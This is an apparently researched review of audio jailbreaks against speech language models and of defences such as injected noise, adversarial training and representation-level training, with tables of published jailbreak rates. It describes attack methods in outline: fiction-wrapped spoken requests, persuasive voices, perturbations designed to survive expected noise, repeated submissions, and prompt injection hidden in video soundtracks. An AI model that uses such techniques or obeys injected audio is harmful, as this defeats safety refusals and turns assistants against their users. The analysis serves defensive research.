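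As the researchers optimised the music recording without limiting the size of the perturbation, Whisper began to transcribe it as hateful remarks in the first person, though listeners would hear no such speech. A perturbation that resembles words to an encoder might resist noise better than a more arbitrary pattern, because developers train encoders to recognise speech in imperfect recordings.

The denoising result does not support this idea. Denoising cut the success rate of the unlimited music jailbreak from 40.0% to 11.7%, one of the largest drops in the test, but cut that of the fainter version only from 26.7% to 20.0%. The transcripts of the faint versions stayed normal throughout, so hidden words aren't necessary for success either. But a denoiser may remove the very hiss that the encoder processes as speech, whereas added noise would leave it there. Only a test with added noise would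 show whether such perturbations are more durable.

### Requests that rely on their wording

Attacks made of intelligible words, such as a harmful request disguised as a story, survive any noise level that leaves speech understandable. A model that can follow an honest user's question through the noise can also follow the harmful request.

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well such requests work. They took an existing text jailbreak that places a harmful request inside several layers of fiction and converted it to speech in a neutral voice and in five persuasive styles, such as authoritative or friendly. The attacker needs no gradients or other access to the model's internals. The table gives jailbreak rates in per cent on requests from the same benchmark.

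| Request | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, neutral voice | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Plain request, urgent voice | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Story, written text | 40.0 | 84.0 |
| Story, neutral voice | 47.3 | 88.0 |
| Story, most successful of five styles | 66.7 | 88.3 |

In Yu and colleagues' results, wording made a much larger difference than delivery, although they emphasise delivery. In a neutral voice, turning the request into a story raised the rate on GPT-4o Realtime from 1.0% to 47.3%. The best speaking style added another 19 points, partly because it was chosen afterwards as the highest of five results. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, delivery added almost nothing. Newer models have replaced both systems and may respond differently, but the relative importance of wording and delivery matters more here than the exact rates.

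The attack also worked when people, rather than a speech synthesiser, read the stories aloud for 20 requests. When read in an authoritative style, 55% of the stories worked on GPT-4o and 70% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 50% and 60% for the written versions. These differences amount to only one or two requests, so they mean little. A new speaker with a different microphone changes practically every sample in the recording, far more than faint noise does, so an attack that still works can't depend on exact sample values.

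These results come from tests without added noise, so they are only indirect evidence against noise as a defence. The result from Jin and colleagues is more direct. It covers only a few open models and two ways of wording a request, but it matches the prediction.

Louder noise would eventually make such requests unintelligible, but by then the service would have stopped working. At the loudest setting in *SPIRIT*, Qwen2-Audio got 28% of words wrong in otherwise clear audiobook recordings, and a listener can often follow a story with more than a quarter of its words missing. Stories also repeat words. If a key word occurred five times and noise hid each occurrence half the time, the model would recognise it at least once in 31 cases out of 32. An ordinary short question doesn't have this repetition, so noise could well harm honest users before it stopped the attack.

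Tone of voice may be easier to disrupt than wording. In *SPIRIT*, noise made Qwen2-Audio worse at recognising emotion, so it might also weaken any advantage an attacker gains from an authoritative or friendly voice. On GPT-4o Realtime, this would at most lower the jailbreak rate to the 47.3% measured with a neutral voice. The same reasoning applies to attacks that change a speaker's accent or pitch. These changes affect the whole recording, and a listener can hear them clearly through a moderate hiss.

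If noise did lower the jailbreak rate for such requests, the model might be producing more broken answers rather than more refusals. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the story worked less often in speech than in writing, but Yu and colleagues found that only 13.1% of the failures were real refusals. In the rest, the model stopped too early, repeated the same sentences endlessly, or did both. They suspect that small variations in the sound destabilise this relatively small model. Added noise could have the same effect.

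An operator can also defend against attacks based on wording by transcribing the speech and checking the text before the model answers. A good story may fool the checker too, but the checker at least receives the wording the attack relies on. Checking the transcript is much less useful against an optimised perturbation. Gupta and colleagues found that faint jailbreaks left the transcript unchanged, and Chen and colleagues report that Llama-Guard-3, a safety filter from Meta, was ineffective against their attack when the attacker added a sound after the user's words. When the added sound is music, there may be no suspicious words to transcribe. Transcript checks and added noise therefore cover different attacks, and noise alone has almost no effect on a spoken story.

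## Attackers who know that noise will be added

Peri and colleagues cut the jailbreak rate of their two-stage Flan-T5 model from 90.9% to 2.5% by adding 24 dB noise, but they had computed the attacks against the undefended model. An attacker who expects the noise can look for a perturbation that works under many random samples of it.

Attackers may know about the defence, because noise injection is a published idea. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a system works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites an 1883 work on cryptography for this convention. Only the random numbers stay secret, because the system draws them after the recording arrives.

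In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. They also point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack to show that a defence fails, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

### Randomised image defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to protect against white-box attackers, but none had a mathematical guarantee. The team broke six completely and one partly, using perturbations no larger than the original papers allowed. Three of the six relied on randomness.

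Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. By then, nearly everyone who proposed a defence tested it against adaptive attacks, but these tests were often too weak. The team got around all thirteen defences, though their attacks did not always reduce the defended model's accuracy to zero.

The table shows the classifier's accuracy under attack for four defences that use randomness. The first two come from the 2018 study and the last two from the 2020 study.

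| Defence | Earlier attack | Stronger adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly resizing and padding the image | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Transforming the image, in several cases randomly | over 60% | 0% |
| Blending the image with randomly chosen others | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Dropping random pixels and reconstructing the image | 35% | 15% |

The third defence looks like a partial success until one compares it with the same classifier undefended, which was right 42.5% of the time.

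The first defence resized and padded the image at random each time the classifier ran. Its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out. They counted a success only if the image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten, so the successful perturbations hardly depended on how the image was resized and padded.

Another of the thirteen defences adds random noise to an image and raises an alarm if the classifier's scores shift too much. Rajaratnam and Kalita used a similar method on spoken commands. The image defence's inventors reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks, but the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues fooled the classifier every time without setting off the alarm.

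Their explanation also applies to speech. When an attack looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds, even a little noise can make that perturbation fail. The *SpeechGuard* attack probably had this weakness because it stopped at the first harmful answer. The weakness comes from how the attack searches, and an attacker who knows that noise will be added can produce inputs that tolerate it as well as ordinary inputs do.

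The thirteen defences include one for speech recognition. It transcribes a random length of audio from the start of the recording and checks that the result matches the start of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues obtained their chosen transcript and passed the check every time. The median peak of the perturbation rose only from 41 to 46 units on the 16-bit scale, or about 1 dB.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* also finds that, among defences that randomly process inputs in general, most have too little randomness to withstand even standard gradient attacks. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve defences for text models, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

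This record doesn't predict a jailbreak rate for a speech language model. Making a classifier choose a wrong label is often easier than making a language model write a relevant harmful answer, and image researchers usually limit the size of the perturbation. But the record is a good reason not to rely on the 2.5% figure.

### SpeechGuard's adaptive test

Peri and colleagues ran an adaptive test on the two-stage Flan-T5 model with 24 dB noise. They mention the test briefly in the main text and give the numbers in an appendix. Tramèr and colleagues instead recommend making adaptive tests central and putting attacks that ignore the defence in an appendix, as a sanity check.

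| | Jailbreak rate within 50 steps | Jailbreak rate within 100 steps | Average SPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 80% | 90.9% | 60 dB |
| 24 dB noise, attacker prepared for it | about 60% | 68.2% | 10 dB |

Noise at this level prevented about 97% of the jailbreaks when the attacker ignored it, but only a quarter of them when the attacker prepared for it. If the test used 176 recordings, which fits both percentages, the attack succeeded on 160 without the defence and on 120 with it.

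The perturbations became much louder. SPR fell by 50 dB, which means they had 100,000 times as much energy relative to the speech. Their average amplitude rose from a thousandth of the speech's to nearly a third, which gave them about 25 times the energy of the defender's noise.

The linear model predicts a far smaller increase. For the five-second clip from earlier examples, 24 dB noise moves the recording about 0.0032 along the gradient. To work on 99% of noise draws, a perturbation needs a margin of 2.33 times that distance, or 0.0074. Adding this margin to the 0.014 length of a 60 dB perturbation gives 0.0215, or an SPR of about 56 dB. The attack in the test was 46 dB louder than that.

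One possible reason is that harmful answers occupy a narrow or jagged region, so noise is an obstacle even to a prepared attacker. Another is that the attack was inefficient. The researchers set no limit on loudness and used steps of 0.0001 per sample, ten times larger than before, because smaller steps did not work well against the defence. The 10 dB figure is the loudness of this particular attack, and a better one might succeed while being much quieter.

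The figure also fits poorly with the step size. A hundred steps of 0.0001 can't change any sample by more than 0.01. For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, the SPR must therefore be at least 14 dB. An SPR of 10 dB would require speech with an amplitude of 0.032 or less, and most of the successful attacks took no more than 50 steps, which would require even quieter speech. The recordings may have been quiet, or the published description may leave something out. The factor of 100,000 is only as reliable as the reported averages.

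### How much more effort would achieve

The test stopped after 100 steps, and Peri and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget could do better. The second 50 steps added about 8 percentage points with the defence and 11 without it. The gains were slowing in both cases but had not clearly stopped.

On undefended Qwen2-Audio, most attacks in *SPIRIT* needed hundreds of steps, so a test that stopped at 100 would have made the model look much safer than it was. In one of the image evaluations by Tramèr and colleagues, a defended classifier was right 20% of the time after 50 attack steps and 10% of the time after 250. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap an attacker's computing effort artificially. Making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the model more robust.

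Both groups also treat a success rate below 100% as a warning sign when an attack has no size limit, because an attacker who can replace the whole input should eventually get any output the model can produce. Jailbreaks differ slightly, since a weak model may agree to help but then write nothing that is both harmful and relevant. Even so, the 68.2% success rate probably understates what a persistent attacker could achieve.

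In another respect it may overstate the attacker's success. The search appears to have stopped at the first harmful answer, and Peri and colleagues do not report whether the same recordings worked again with new noise. Suppose a recording had a 5% chance of working each time new noise was added. Fifty independent attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 92% of the time, but a single submission to the real service would fail 95% of the time.

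The attacker could submit the recording again. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested was so variable that it misclassified an unperturbed image 5% to 10% of the time. They note that an attacker could beat it by sending the same image repeatedly. An adaptive test of noise injection should therefore report the success rate for one submission and for several.

### Who would hear the attack?

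Peri and colleagues present the louder perturbations as a benefit of the defence. Whether they are depends on who is listening.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the developer's rules, from prompt injections, in which somebody else tries to turn the system against the user. In a jailbreak, a user who wants instructions for fraud can upload the recording from home, where nobody else needs to hear it. For this attacker, an SPR of 10 dB is hardly worse than one of 60 dB. The harmful questions in *SpeechGuard* represent this situation.

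Loudness matters much more in a prompt injection. An attacker might add a perturbation to the soundtrack of a video that a user asks an assistant to summarise. Few people would notice the perturbation at 60 dB, but at 10 dB many would hear that something was wrong. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) concerns attacks of this kind. A defence that forced such attackers to use audible perturbations would be useful if the user listened to the audio, but an assistant may process voicemail or meeting recordings with nobody listening.

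Listeners may also hear a perturbation without recognising it as an attack. Chen and colleagues added perturbations to music and sound effects as well as to speech, and a user might assume that an odd burst of music came from a nearby television. An attacker who disguises the perturbation this way can make it quite loud.

An automatic check for loud perturbations would reject many honest users if it relied on loudness alone, because background noise in a kitchen or a moving car can easily reach a similar level. A subtler detector would need its own test against attackers who know how it works.

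Somebody who has downloaded an open model can run it without the noise, so the defence doesn't stop them from getting harmful text. An adaptive white-box attack on a service makes more sense when the service offers something the downloaded copy lacks, such as access to a user's accounts or private data. This again suggests prompt injection, where it can matter that people don't hear the attack.

An attacker who targets a closed commercial model has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring. Tramèr and colleagues note that transfer attacks often need significantly larger perturbations than white-box attacks. A user attacking from home can accept the extra loudness, so the low transfer rates of the very faint perturbations in *SpeechGuard* may understate this threat.

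### Missing tests

Peri and colleagues tested only one model against attackers who had prepared for the noise. Such attackers might succeed more often against the Mistral models, which were easier to attack without a defence.

The study tested adaptive attacks only at the loudest of its four noise levels. Quieter noise should be easier for an attacker to allow for, so the 5.0% and 8.1% jailbreak rates for the Flan-T5 models at 60 dB may be the least dependable results in the study. An operator would want adaptive jailbreak rates and helpfulness scores at the same noise level, but the study doesn't report both for any level.

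No later adaptive test of noise injection on a speech language model has been found, though one may exist. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* covers several kinds of audio processing. The most effective was EnCodec, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs sound. It stopped almost every attack, but the paper warns that an attacker who knows about such a defence could design an attack to bypass it.

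A mathematical certificate would hold regardless of what the attacker knows, as long as the perturbation is small enough. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends randomized smoothing to models that generate text from images, and shows that it can work with 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies than usual with minimal loss. For the five-second clip with 24 dB noise, a model that refused on 99% of noisy copies would have a certified radius of about 0.0074, enough to cover perturbations at 66 dB or fainter. A perturbation at 10 dB is about 600 times larger than that radius.

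## When random noise weakens refusals, and training against it

An operator who injects noise adds it to every recording, not only to attacked ones. Most harmful requests probably come from people who ask directly, without an attack, and a safety-trained model refuses most of them. If the noise makes the model comply with some requests it would have refused, the defence causes jailbreaks that require no skill.

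The worry has some basis, because developers have mostly taught refusals with written text or clean speech. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) put 350 harmful questions to several models, five times each. Qwen-7B-Chat, which they treat as the text model behind Qwen2-Audio, gave a harmful answer in 2.2% of attempts. Qwen2-Audio did so in 6.6% of attempts when the questions were written and 10.1% when they were spoken. Training on audio had evidently weakened the refusals, and using speech weakened them a little further.

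More recent models may not have this gap. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that models still often refuse openly harmful requests when these are given as audio instead of text, and that Gemini models refuse them more often as audio. Neither comparison involved added noise.

### Random noise without an attack

As a baseline for their attacks, Peri and colleagues added white noise to ordinary recordings of harmful questions. They used only recordings that the model had previously answered safely, tested each with three new samples of noise, and counted a jailbreak if any of the three answers was both harmful and relevant. The table gives the jailbreak rates in per cent.

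| Model | Recordings | 30 dB noise | 60 dB noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, direct | about 351 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Flan-T5, two-stage | about 351 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Mistral | about 292 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-FT | 302 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| SpeechGPT | 158 | 20.3 | 22.2 |

The team's own four models stayed below 8%, but SpeechGPT, a public model, gave a harmful answer to about one question in five.

A recording counts as a success if any of three tries succeeds, so these figures overstate the success rate for a defence that draws noise once. The single-draw rate could be as low as a third of the reported one. For SpeechGPT at 60 dB, it would be between 7.4% and 22.2%, or 8.0% if all recordings were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent.

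The counting rule also distorts a comparison in the paper. Perturbations computed on two Flan-T5 models jailbroke SpeechGPT on 6.3% and 10.4% of recordings, and Peri and colleagues describe them as less effective than random noise. But they appear to have tried each of these perturbations once per recording, whereas they tried random noise three times. With one try each, the two may be about equally effective.

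More seriously, the paper reports no control that reran the same recordings without noise. If SpeechGPT chose its words partly at random, as many language models do, it would have given harmful answers to some questions on a later try even without noise. Its relevance and safety scores imply that it gave harmful, relevant answers to 30% of the full question set without noise. This test used only the 158 recordings that happened to get a safe and relevant answer the first time.

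The results at the two noise levels also point to variation between runs. Noise at 60 dB has a thousandth of the energy of noise at 30 dB, yet the quieter noise jailbroke SpeechGPT on 35 recordings and the louder noise on 32. If the noise were the main cause, the louder noise should have caused more jailbreaks.

Among the team's own models, Mistral-FT had extra safety training on written requests, but noise jailbroke it on 22 recordings, compared with 10 for plain Mistral. This training evidently did not make its refusals more resistant to noise, though chance could account for part of the difference.

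Even a low rate of harmful answers caused by noise matters to an operator if plain requests greatly outnumber optimised ones. With 60 dB noise, Mistral-FT's jailbreak rate under optimised attacks fell by 88 points, but the model gave harmful answers to 1.7% to 5.0% of the plain requests it had previously handled safely. On these figures, noise lowers the total number of harmful answers only if more than about 2% to 5% of harmful requests carry an optimised perturbation. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it omits any plain requests that noise turns from a harmful answer into a refusal.

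### Background noise on nine models

To include changes in both directions, a test has to keep the requests that already got harmful answers. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,497 openly harmful questions and 2,203 whose harm is less explicit. They turned each question into audio with a speech synthesiser and applied twenty separate edits, including three kinds of background noise.

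Each model answered each recording once. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and only answers longer than 50 words could count as jailbreaks. The table shows the jailbreak rate for openly harmful questions in per cent, then the change in percentage points with each kind of noise.

| Model | No noise | White noise | Machine noise | Crowd noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
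| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | −0.4 | −5.5 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | −4.6 | −6.1 | −7.7 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4 | +7.0 | +20.3 | +16.1 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3 | +22.3 | +28.6 | +27.6 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +4.4 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6 | +1.2 | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2 | −4.3 | −1.1 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

The paper gives only one noise level, an SNR of −30 dB. The noise was presumably 30 dB quieter than the speech, which matches one of the levels in *SpeechGuard*. An SNR of −30 dB would literally mean that the noise had a thousand times the energy of the speech, which would make the speech unintelligible to any model. BLSP's jailbreak rate stayed within a point of its original value, so the questions it received must still have been intelligible.

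White noise clearly raised the jailbreak rate only on the two SALMONN models. On most of the others, chance alone could produce a difference of about two points, so the drops on Qwen2-Audio and MiniCPM-o-2.6 are probably real, but the small rise on R1-AQA may not be. The Qwen2-Audio result agrees with that of Djanibekov and colleagues, who found that much louder noise never made the model answer a plain harmful request.

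SpeechGPT's result is compatible with the one-in-five rate in the earlier test, though the two look very different. Suppose noise turns some refusals into harmful answers and an equal number of harmful answers into refusals. Peri and colleagues would record only the new harmful answers, and Cheng and colleagues would record no change. Variation between runs would produce the same pattern.

To save money, the team tested GPT-4o-Audio on only 262 openly harmful questions and 237 less explicit ones. Without noise, the model gave two harmful answers in each set. White noise did not increase either number. The largest increase came from machine noise, which raised the number of harmful answers to the less explicit questions from two to six.

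Changes on those less explicit questions were generally smaller. White noise raised the rate by 4.9 points on SALMONN-7B and 5.0 points on SALMONN-13B, and changed it by no more than 1.3 points on the other models.

#### Did SALMONN have refusals to lose?

The rise of 22.3 points on SALMONN-13B is the strongest evidence that random noise can be dangerous, but it may have little to do with refusals. Both SALMONN models use versions of Vicuna, a text model that Yang and colleagues describe as lacking safety training. They compared the opening words of answers and found that SALMONN's harmless answers mostly began like its harmful ones, not with an apology or a refusal. They concluded that the models try to answer nearly everything, and that many answers are harmless only because they are irrelevant.

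Noise could therefore have raised the rate by making SALMONN's answers longer or more relevant. Length alone could matter, because a harmful answer counts as a failure at 45 words but as a jailbreak at 55.

Other audio edits can weaken refusals too. Eighteen of the twenty edits raised SALMONN-13B's jailbreak rate, and doubling the volume of the first second of the recording added 16.1 points. Operators whose models have well-trained refusals shouldn't expect 30 dB noise to add 22 points to the jailbreak rate.

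Three volunteers also judged seven models' answers to 262 unedited questions, and their jailbreak rates were up to 4.5 points higher than Llama Guard 3's. This suggests the classifier was fairly strict about what it counted as a jailbreak. The volunteers did not judge answers to noisy recordings, where longer or more confused answers might affect the classifier's accuracy.

#### Repeated attempts

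The average change in jailbreak success can understate a large gain for an attacker who keeps trying. Cheng and colleagues made 32 versions of each of the 262 questions, combining changes of voice or emotion, emphasis, speed and background noise. They counted a question as jailbroken if any version worked.

| Model | Original recording | Any of 32 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 13.3% | 48.8% |
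| VITA-1.5 | 3.4% | 47.7% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 16.8% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 8.4% |

On Qwen2-Audio, nineteen of the twenty individual edits lowered the average jailbreak rate for openly harmful questions, but trying 32 combinations of edits more than tripled it. Different questions must have worked in different versions. The test doesn't separate the effect of noise from that of the other edits, and it has no comparison with 32 attempts on the unedited recording. Still, injected noise also changes with every attempt, so an operator should measure the jailbreak rate over repeated plain requests too.

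### Noise beside a written question

Some models accept text and audio together, so a user can type a harmful question and attach a meaningless sound. Yang and colleagues tried this on four open models with clips of 2 to 14 seconds. The clips contained silence, Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as their speech recordings, or Gaussian noise with a variance of one, which is extremely loud for digital audio.

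The largest change came on Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio. Without a sound, 19.7% of questions got a harmful answer in at least one of five attempts. Some sounds raised this rate by up to 32.6 points, which would put the highest rate at about 52%. Counting five attempts inflates both rates, but the questions without sound were counted the same way, so this test has the control that the *SpeechGuard* baseline lacks.

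Silence also changed the rate on Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, so part of the effect must come from attaching any audio to a written question, rather than from randomness. With noise injection, the model already receives a recording, so much of this effect would be present even without the added noise. Gaussian noise did more than silence on the SALMONN models, but those models rarely refused to begin with.

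In *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) describe similar experiments in an appendix on unsuccessful work. They attached silence or Gaussian noise to written jailbreaks. The noise raised the jailbreak rate on Qwen2-Audio, and longer clips raised it more, but neither silence nor noise had any effect on other models such as Gemini. They give no figures and do not name the version of Gemini, so the evidence is anecdotal. It is consistent with the small changes on GPT-4o-Audio, and suggests that developers of commercial models have made refusals less sensitive to meaningless sound.

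Results for newer models rarely isolate the effect of noise. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025) reports that edited speech had jailbreak rates of 33% on Qwen2.5-Omni, 12% on Qwen3-Omni and 23% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison combines noise with other edits, so these figures can't show whether noise contributed.

### Possible causes

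Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both look for a cause in the models' internal representations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. They plot these vectors with t-SNE, a method that maps them in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together.

In all three models that *Jailbreak-AudioBench* compares, the audio encoder's output grouped recordings by type of edit, not by meaning. In Qwen2-Audio, the grouping had changed to meaning by layer 8 of the language model, and by layer 31 the edited recordings lay close to the originals. In SALMONN-7B, the edits still formed separate groups at layer 31. MiniCPM-o-2.6 fell between the two. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* argues that a model is vulnerable when it fails to bring its representations of edited recordings close to those of the originals.

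This is plausible, but it doesn't predict whether an edit will raise or lower the jailbreak rate. SALMONN-7B's rate rose by 7.0 points with white noise and fell by 27.6 points with one change of intonation, although both edits stayed separate from the originals in the maps. MiniCPM-o-2.6 was supposed to be the moderately vulnerable case, but white noise lowered its rate almost as much as it lowered Qwen2-Audio's. With only three models, the match between the maps and the jailbreak rates could also be a coincidence.

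Yang and colleagues' maps show that attaching a sound to a written question can move its representation to a distant region, where they consider the model's safety behaviour unpredictable. On SALMONN-7B, silence moved the representations only gradually and hardly changed the jailbreak rate, which supports their account. But Krishnan and colleagues found no clear separation between the representations of successful and failed attempts in attacks that optimised text and audio together. A large shift may therefore make a refusal less reliable without determining whether the model refuses.

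Noise could also weaken refusals by making the model mishear the word that makes a request harmful. The model would then have no reason to refuse, but it would usually be answering a harmless request. For example, one of the models in *SpeechGuard* mistook "laundering money" for "lending money".

Mishearing could cause a true jailbreak if the model recognised the topic but missed the wording that normally triggers a refusal. The published results do not test this directly, but the *SpeechGuard* figures are evidence against it, since noise at 60 dB should rarely hide a word and yet affected SpeechGPT as much as noise at 30 dB. For that model, variation between runs is a simpler explanation than either misheard words or a shift in representations.

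### Adversarial training

If refusals fail because the model was never trained on disturbed audio, developers can add such audio to its training. The standard method is adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly attack the model and train it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs.

Alexos and colleagues tried this on two speech language models built on versions of Flan-T5 with 0.8 and 3 billion parameters. After training the models to transcribe speech and answer spoken questions, they alternated two kinds of training pass:

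1. For each harmful question, use gradients to compute a perturbation that pushes the current model towards agreeing, then train the model to refuse the perturbed recording.
2. Train the model to give helpful answers to ordinary spoken questions.

The harmful questions came to 6,600 synthetic recordings, about four hours of speech. For comparison, the team gave other copies of the models ordinary safety training on the same questions, without perturbations. They then attacked every model using its gradients, so the attacker had full knowledge of the finished defence.

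The table shows the percentage of safe answers from the larger model after up to 50 attack steps. A larger step size allows a louder and stronger attack.

| Attack step size | No safety training | Ordinary safety training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.1 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.0001 | 40.9 | 78.8 | 93.9 |
| 0.0005 | 16.7 | 60.6 | 77.3 |
| 0.001 | 12.1 | 48.5 | 71.2 |

Adversarial training helped at every attack strength, but the strongest attack still got an unsafe answer to more than a quarter of the questions. The smaller model did much worse. Its share of safe answers under that attack rose from 7.6% with ordinary safety training to 33.3% at best.

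The best mixture of training data depended on the model's size. The larger model did best with all 160,000 helpful examples and fell to 18.2% with only 25,000. The smaller model did best with 50,000 and fell to 19.7% with all 160,000. A developer would therefore need to repeat the expensive part of the training to find a good mixture for a new model.

The 71.2% figure represents safe answers to 47 of only 66 synthetic questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 81%. The judge had also missed about a third of unsafe answers in a check against human labels. If it missed the same share here and labelled no safe answers as unsafe, the adversarially trained model answered only about 56% of the questions safely.

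Alexos and colleagues describe the perturbations as barely perceptible, with an SPR above 50 dB. This probably doesn't apply to the strongest attack, whose step size of 0.001 gives an estimated SPR of about 34 dB after a single step, as in *SPIRIT*.

#### What the training costs

Before each training step on the larger model, the procedure runs 50 attack steps on each harmful recording. If half of the 100 extra training passes were adversarial, this comes to about 16.5 million attack steps, counting each recording separately. The team fit the training onto eight graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each by training only a small set of add-on weights. After training, the model needs no extra computation to answer a request, and the defence adds no noise to users' recordings.

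The paper doesn't report how often the models gave helpful answers to harmless questions after adversarial training, so it is unknown whether the training made them less helpful. A model that refused everything would score 100% for safety. The helpful examples in the training mix should discourage this, but only a test on harmless questions could show whether they did.

#### Compared with adding noise

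The study neither compares adversarial training with noise injection nor combines the two. Its results are hard to compare with those of the adaptive test in *SpeechGuard*, even though both include attacks with a step size of 0.0001 on models built on the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5. Within 50 steps, such an attack jailbroke about 60% of recordings with added noise in *SpeechGuard* and drew unsafe answers to 6.1% of questions after adversarial training in the later study.

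But the ordinary safety-trained model in the later study gave unsafe answers to only 21.2% of questions at that step size, without any noise. The undefended model in the earlier study reached about 80% within 50 steps. The models and questions evidently differed too much to rank the two defences.

The training also used optimised perturbations, not random noise. A model that refuses under optimised perturbations might well refuse under random noise too, because random noise moves the recording much less far along the attacker's gradient. Alexos and colleagues did not test this by adding random noise to plain harmful questions.

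### Training against disturbances inside the model

Huang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rebellion*, apply the disturbance to the model's internal representations instead of the waveform. They first taught Qwen2-Audio to write out its reasoning before answering. The training data contained 1,000 examples of reasoning about whether a request is safe, 1,000 maths problems and 1,000 general instructions.

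This ordinary reasoning training stopped plain harmful questions from working but was much less reliable against other attacks. The team noticed that an attack shifted the model's representations of a request, and suspected that this shift caused the jailbreaks. They therefore trained the model to reason safely under the worst shift of a limited size. With w for the model's weights and ε for the shift, the training objective is:

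minimise over w, for the worst ε of size at most ρ: α × safety loss (w, ε) + (1 − α) × ordinary loss (w)

The safety loss is high when the model fails to reproduce the safe reasoning and answer. The number ρ limits the size of the shift, and α sets how much weight safety gets compared with ordinary tasks. Finding the exact worst shift would be slow, so the method takes one step of length ρ in the direction that increases the safety loss fastest:

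ε = ρ × gradient of the safety loss / length of that gradient

It then recomputes the safety loss with this shift in place and updates the weights. Each update needs three gradient computations, compared with two for ordinary reasoning training. If those computations take most of the time, training takes roughly 50% longer, which is far less time than running dozens of attack steps for each recording would add.

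Huang and colleagues tested the result on plain harmful questions, reworded questions and AdvWave, which here appends an optimised sound of about three seconds to the request. They ran AdvWave's optimisation separately for each model. The first three columns of the table give jailbreak rates in per cent, and the last two give accuracy on harmless questions.

| Training | Plain questions | Reworded questions | AdvWave | Maths | Biology |
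|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 68.6 | 90.0 | 5.4 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary reasoning training | 0.0 | 50.6 | 26.3 | 36.3 | 43.6 |
| Rebellion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 36.3 | 46.1 |

The fall on reworded questions is striking because those attacks contain no optimised sound, and noise injection does little against an attack that works through its wording. The improvement didn't reduce accuracy on either harmless test. But those tests used maths and biology questions, which are a poor measure of how the model handles harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They also reveal little about how well it understands real speech, because all the spoken questions were synthesised.

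The AdvWave result depends on the length of the added sound. With a sound of about 12 seconds, the jailbreak rate rose to 32.5% for Rebellion and 90% for ordinary reasoning training. 65% of Rebellion's answers began with "Sure", as the attacker intended, but about half of those did not become jailbreaks. In one published example, the model agrees to write a virus, then starts reasoning about its safety policy and refuses. The attacker had optimised the sound only to produce the opening, and the training seems to have made the model more likely to reconsider afterwards.

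The team recomputed the attack for the trained model but kept the same target, so the attack wasn't adapted to the model's tendency to reconsider. An attacker who knew about this tendency could target a longer stretch of the answer, which would be a more demanding test.

The method is also sensitive to ρ. The results in the table use Rebellion's default value of 10. At 100, the AdvWave rate rose to 28.8%, plain questions began to work again 4.4% of the time, and biology accuracy fell to 38.7%. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a large shift makes the training task too hard to learn.

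Although the paper calls Rebellion noise-robust, it doesn't test the method on recordings with random noise or compare it with noise injection. A developer could combine the two by adding noisy recordings to the training data, at the SNR the operator will later use, with refusals for harmful requests and normal answers for harmless ones. Peri and colleagues suggested training on noisy examples to preserve helpfulness but did not try it. Such training might also keep refusals steady under noise. To check, the developer would need to run plain harmful and harmless requests through the trained model several times each, with and without noise.
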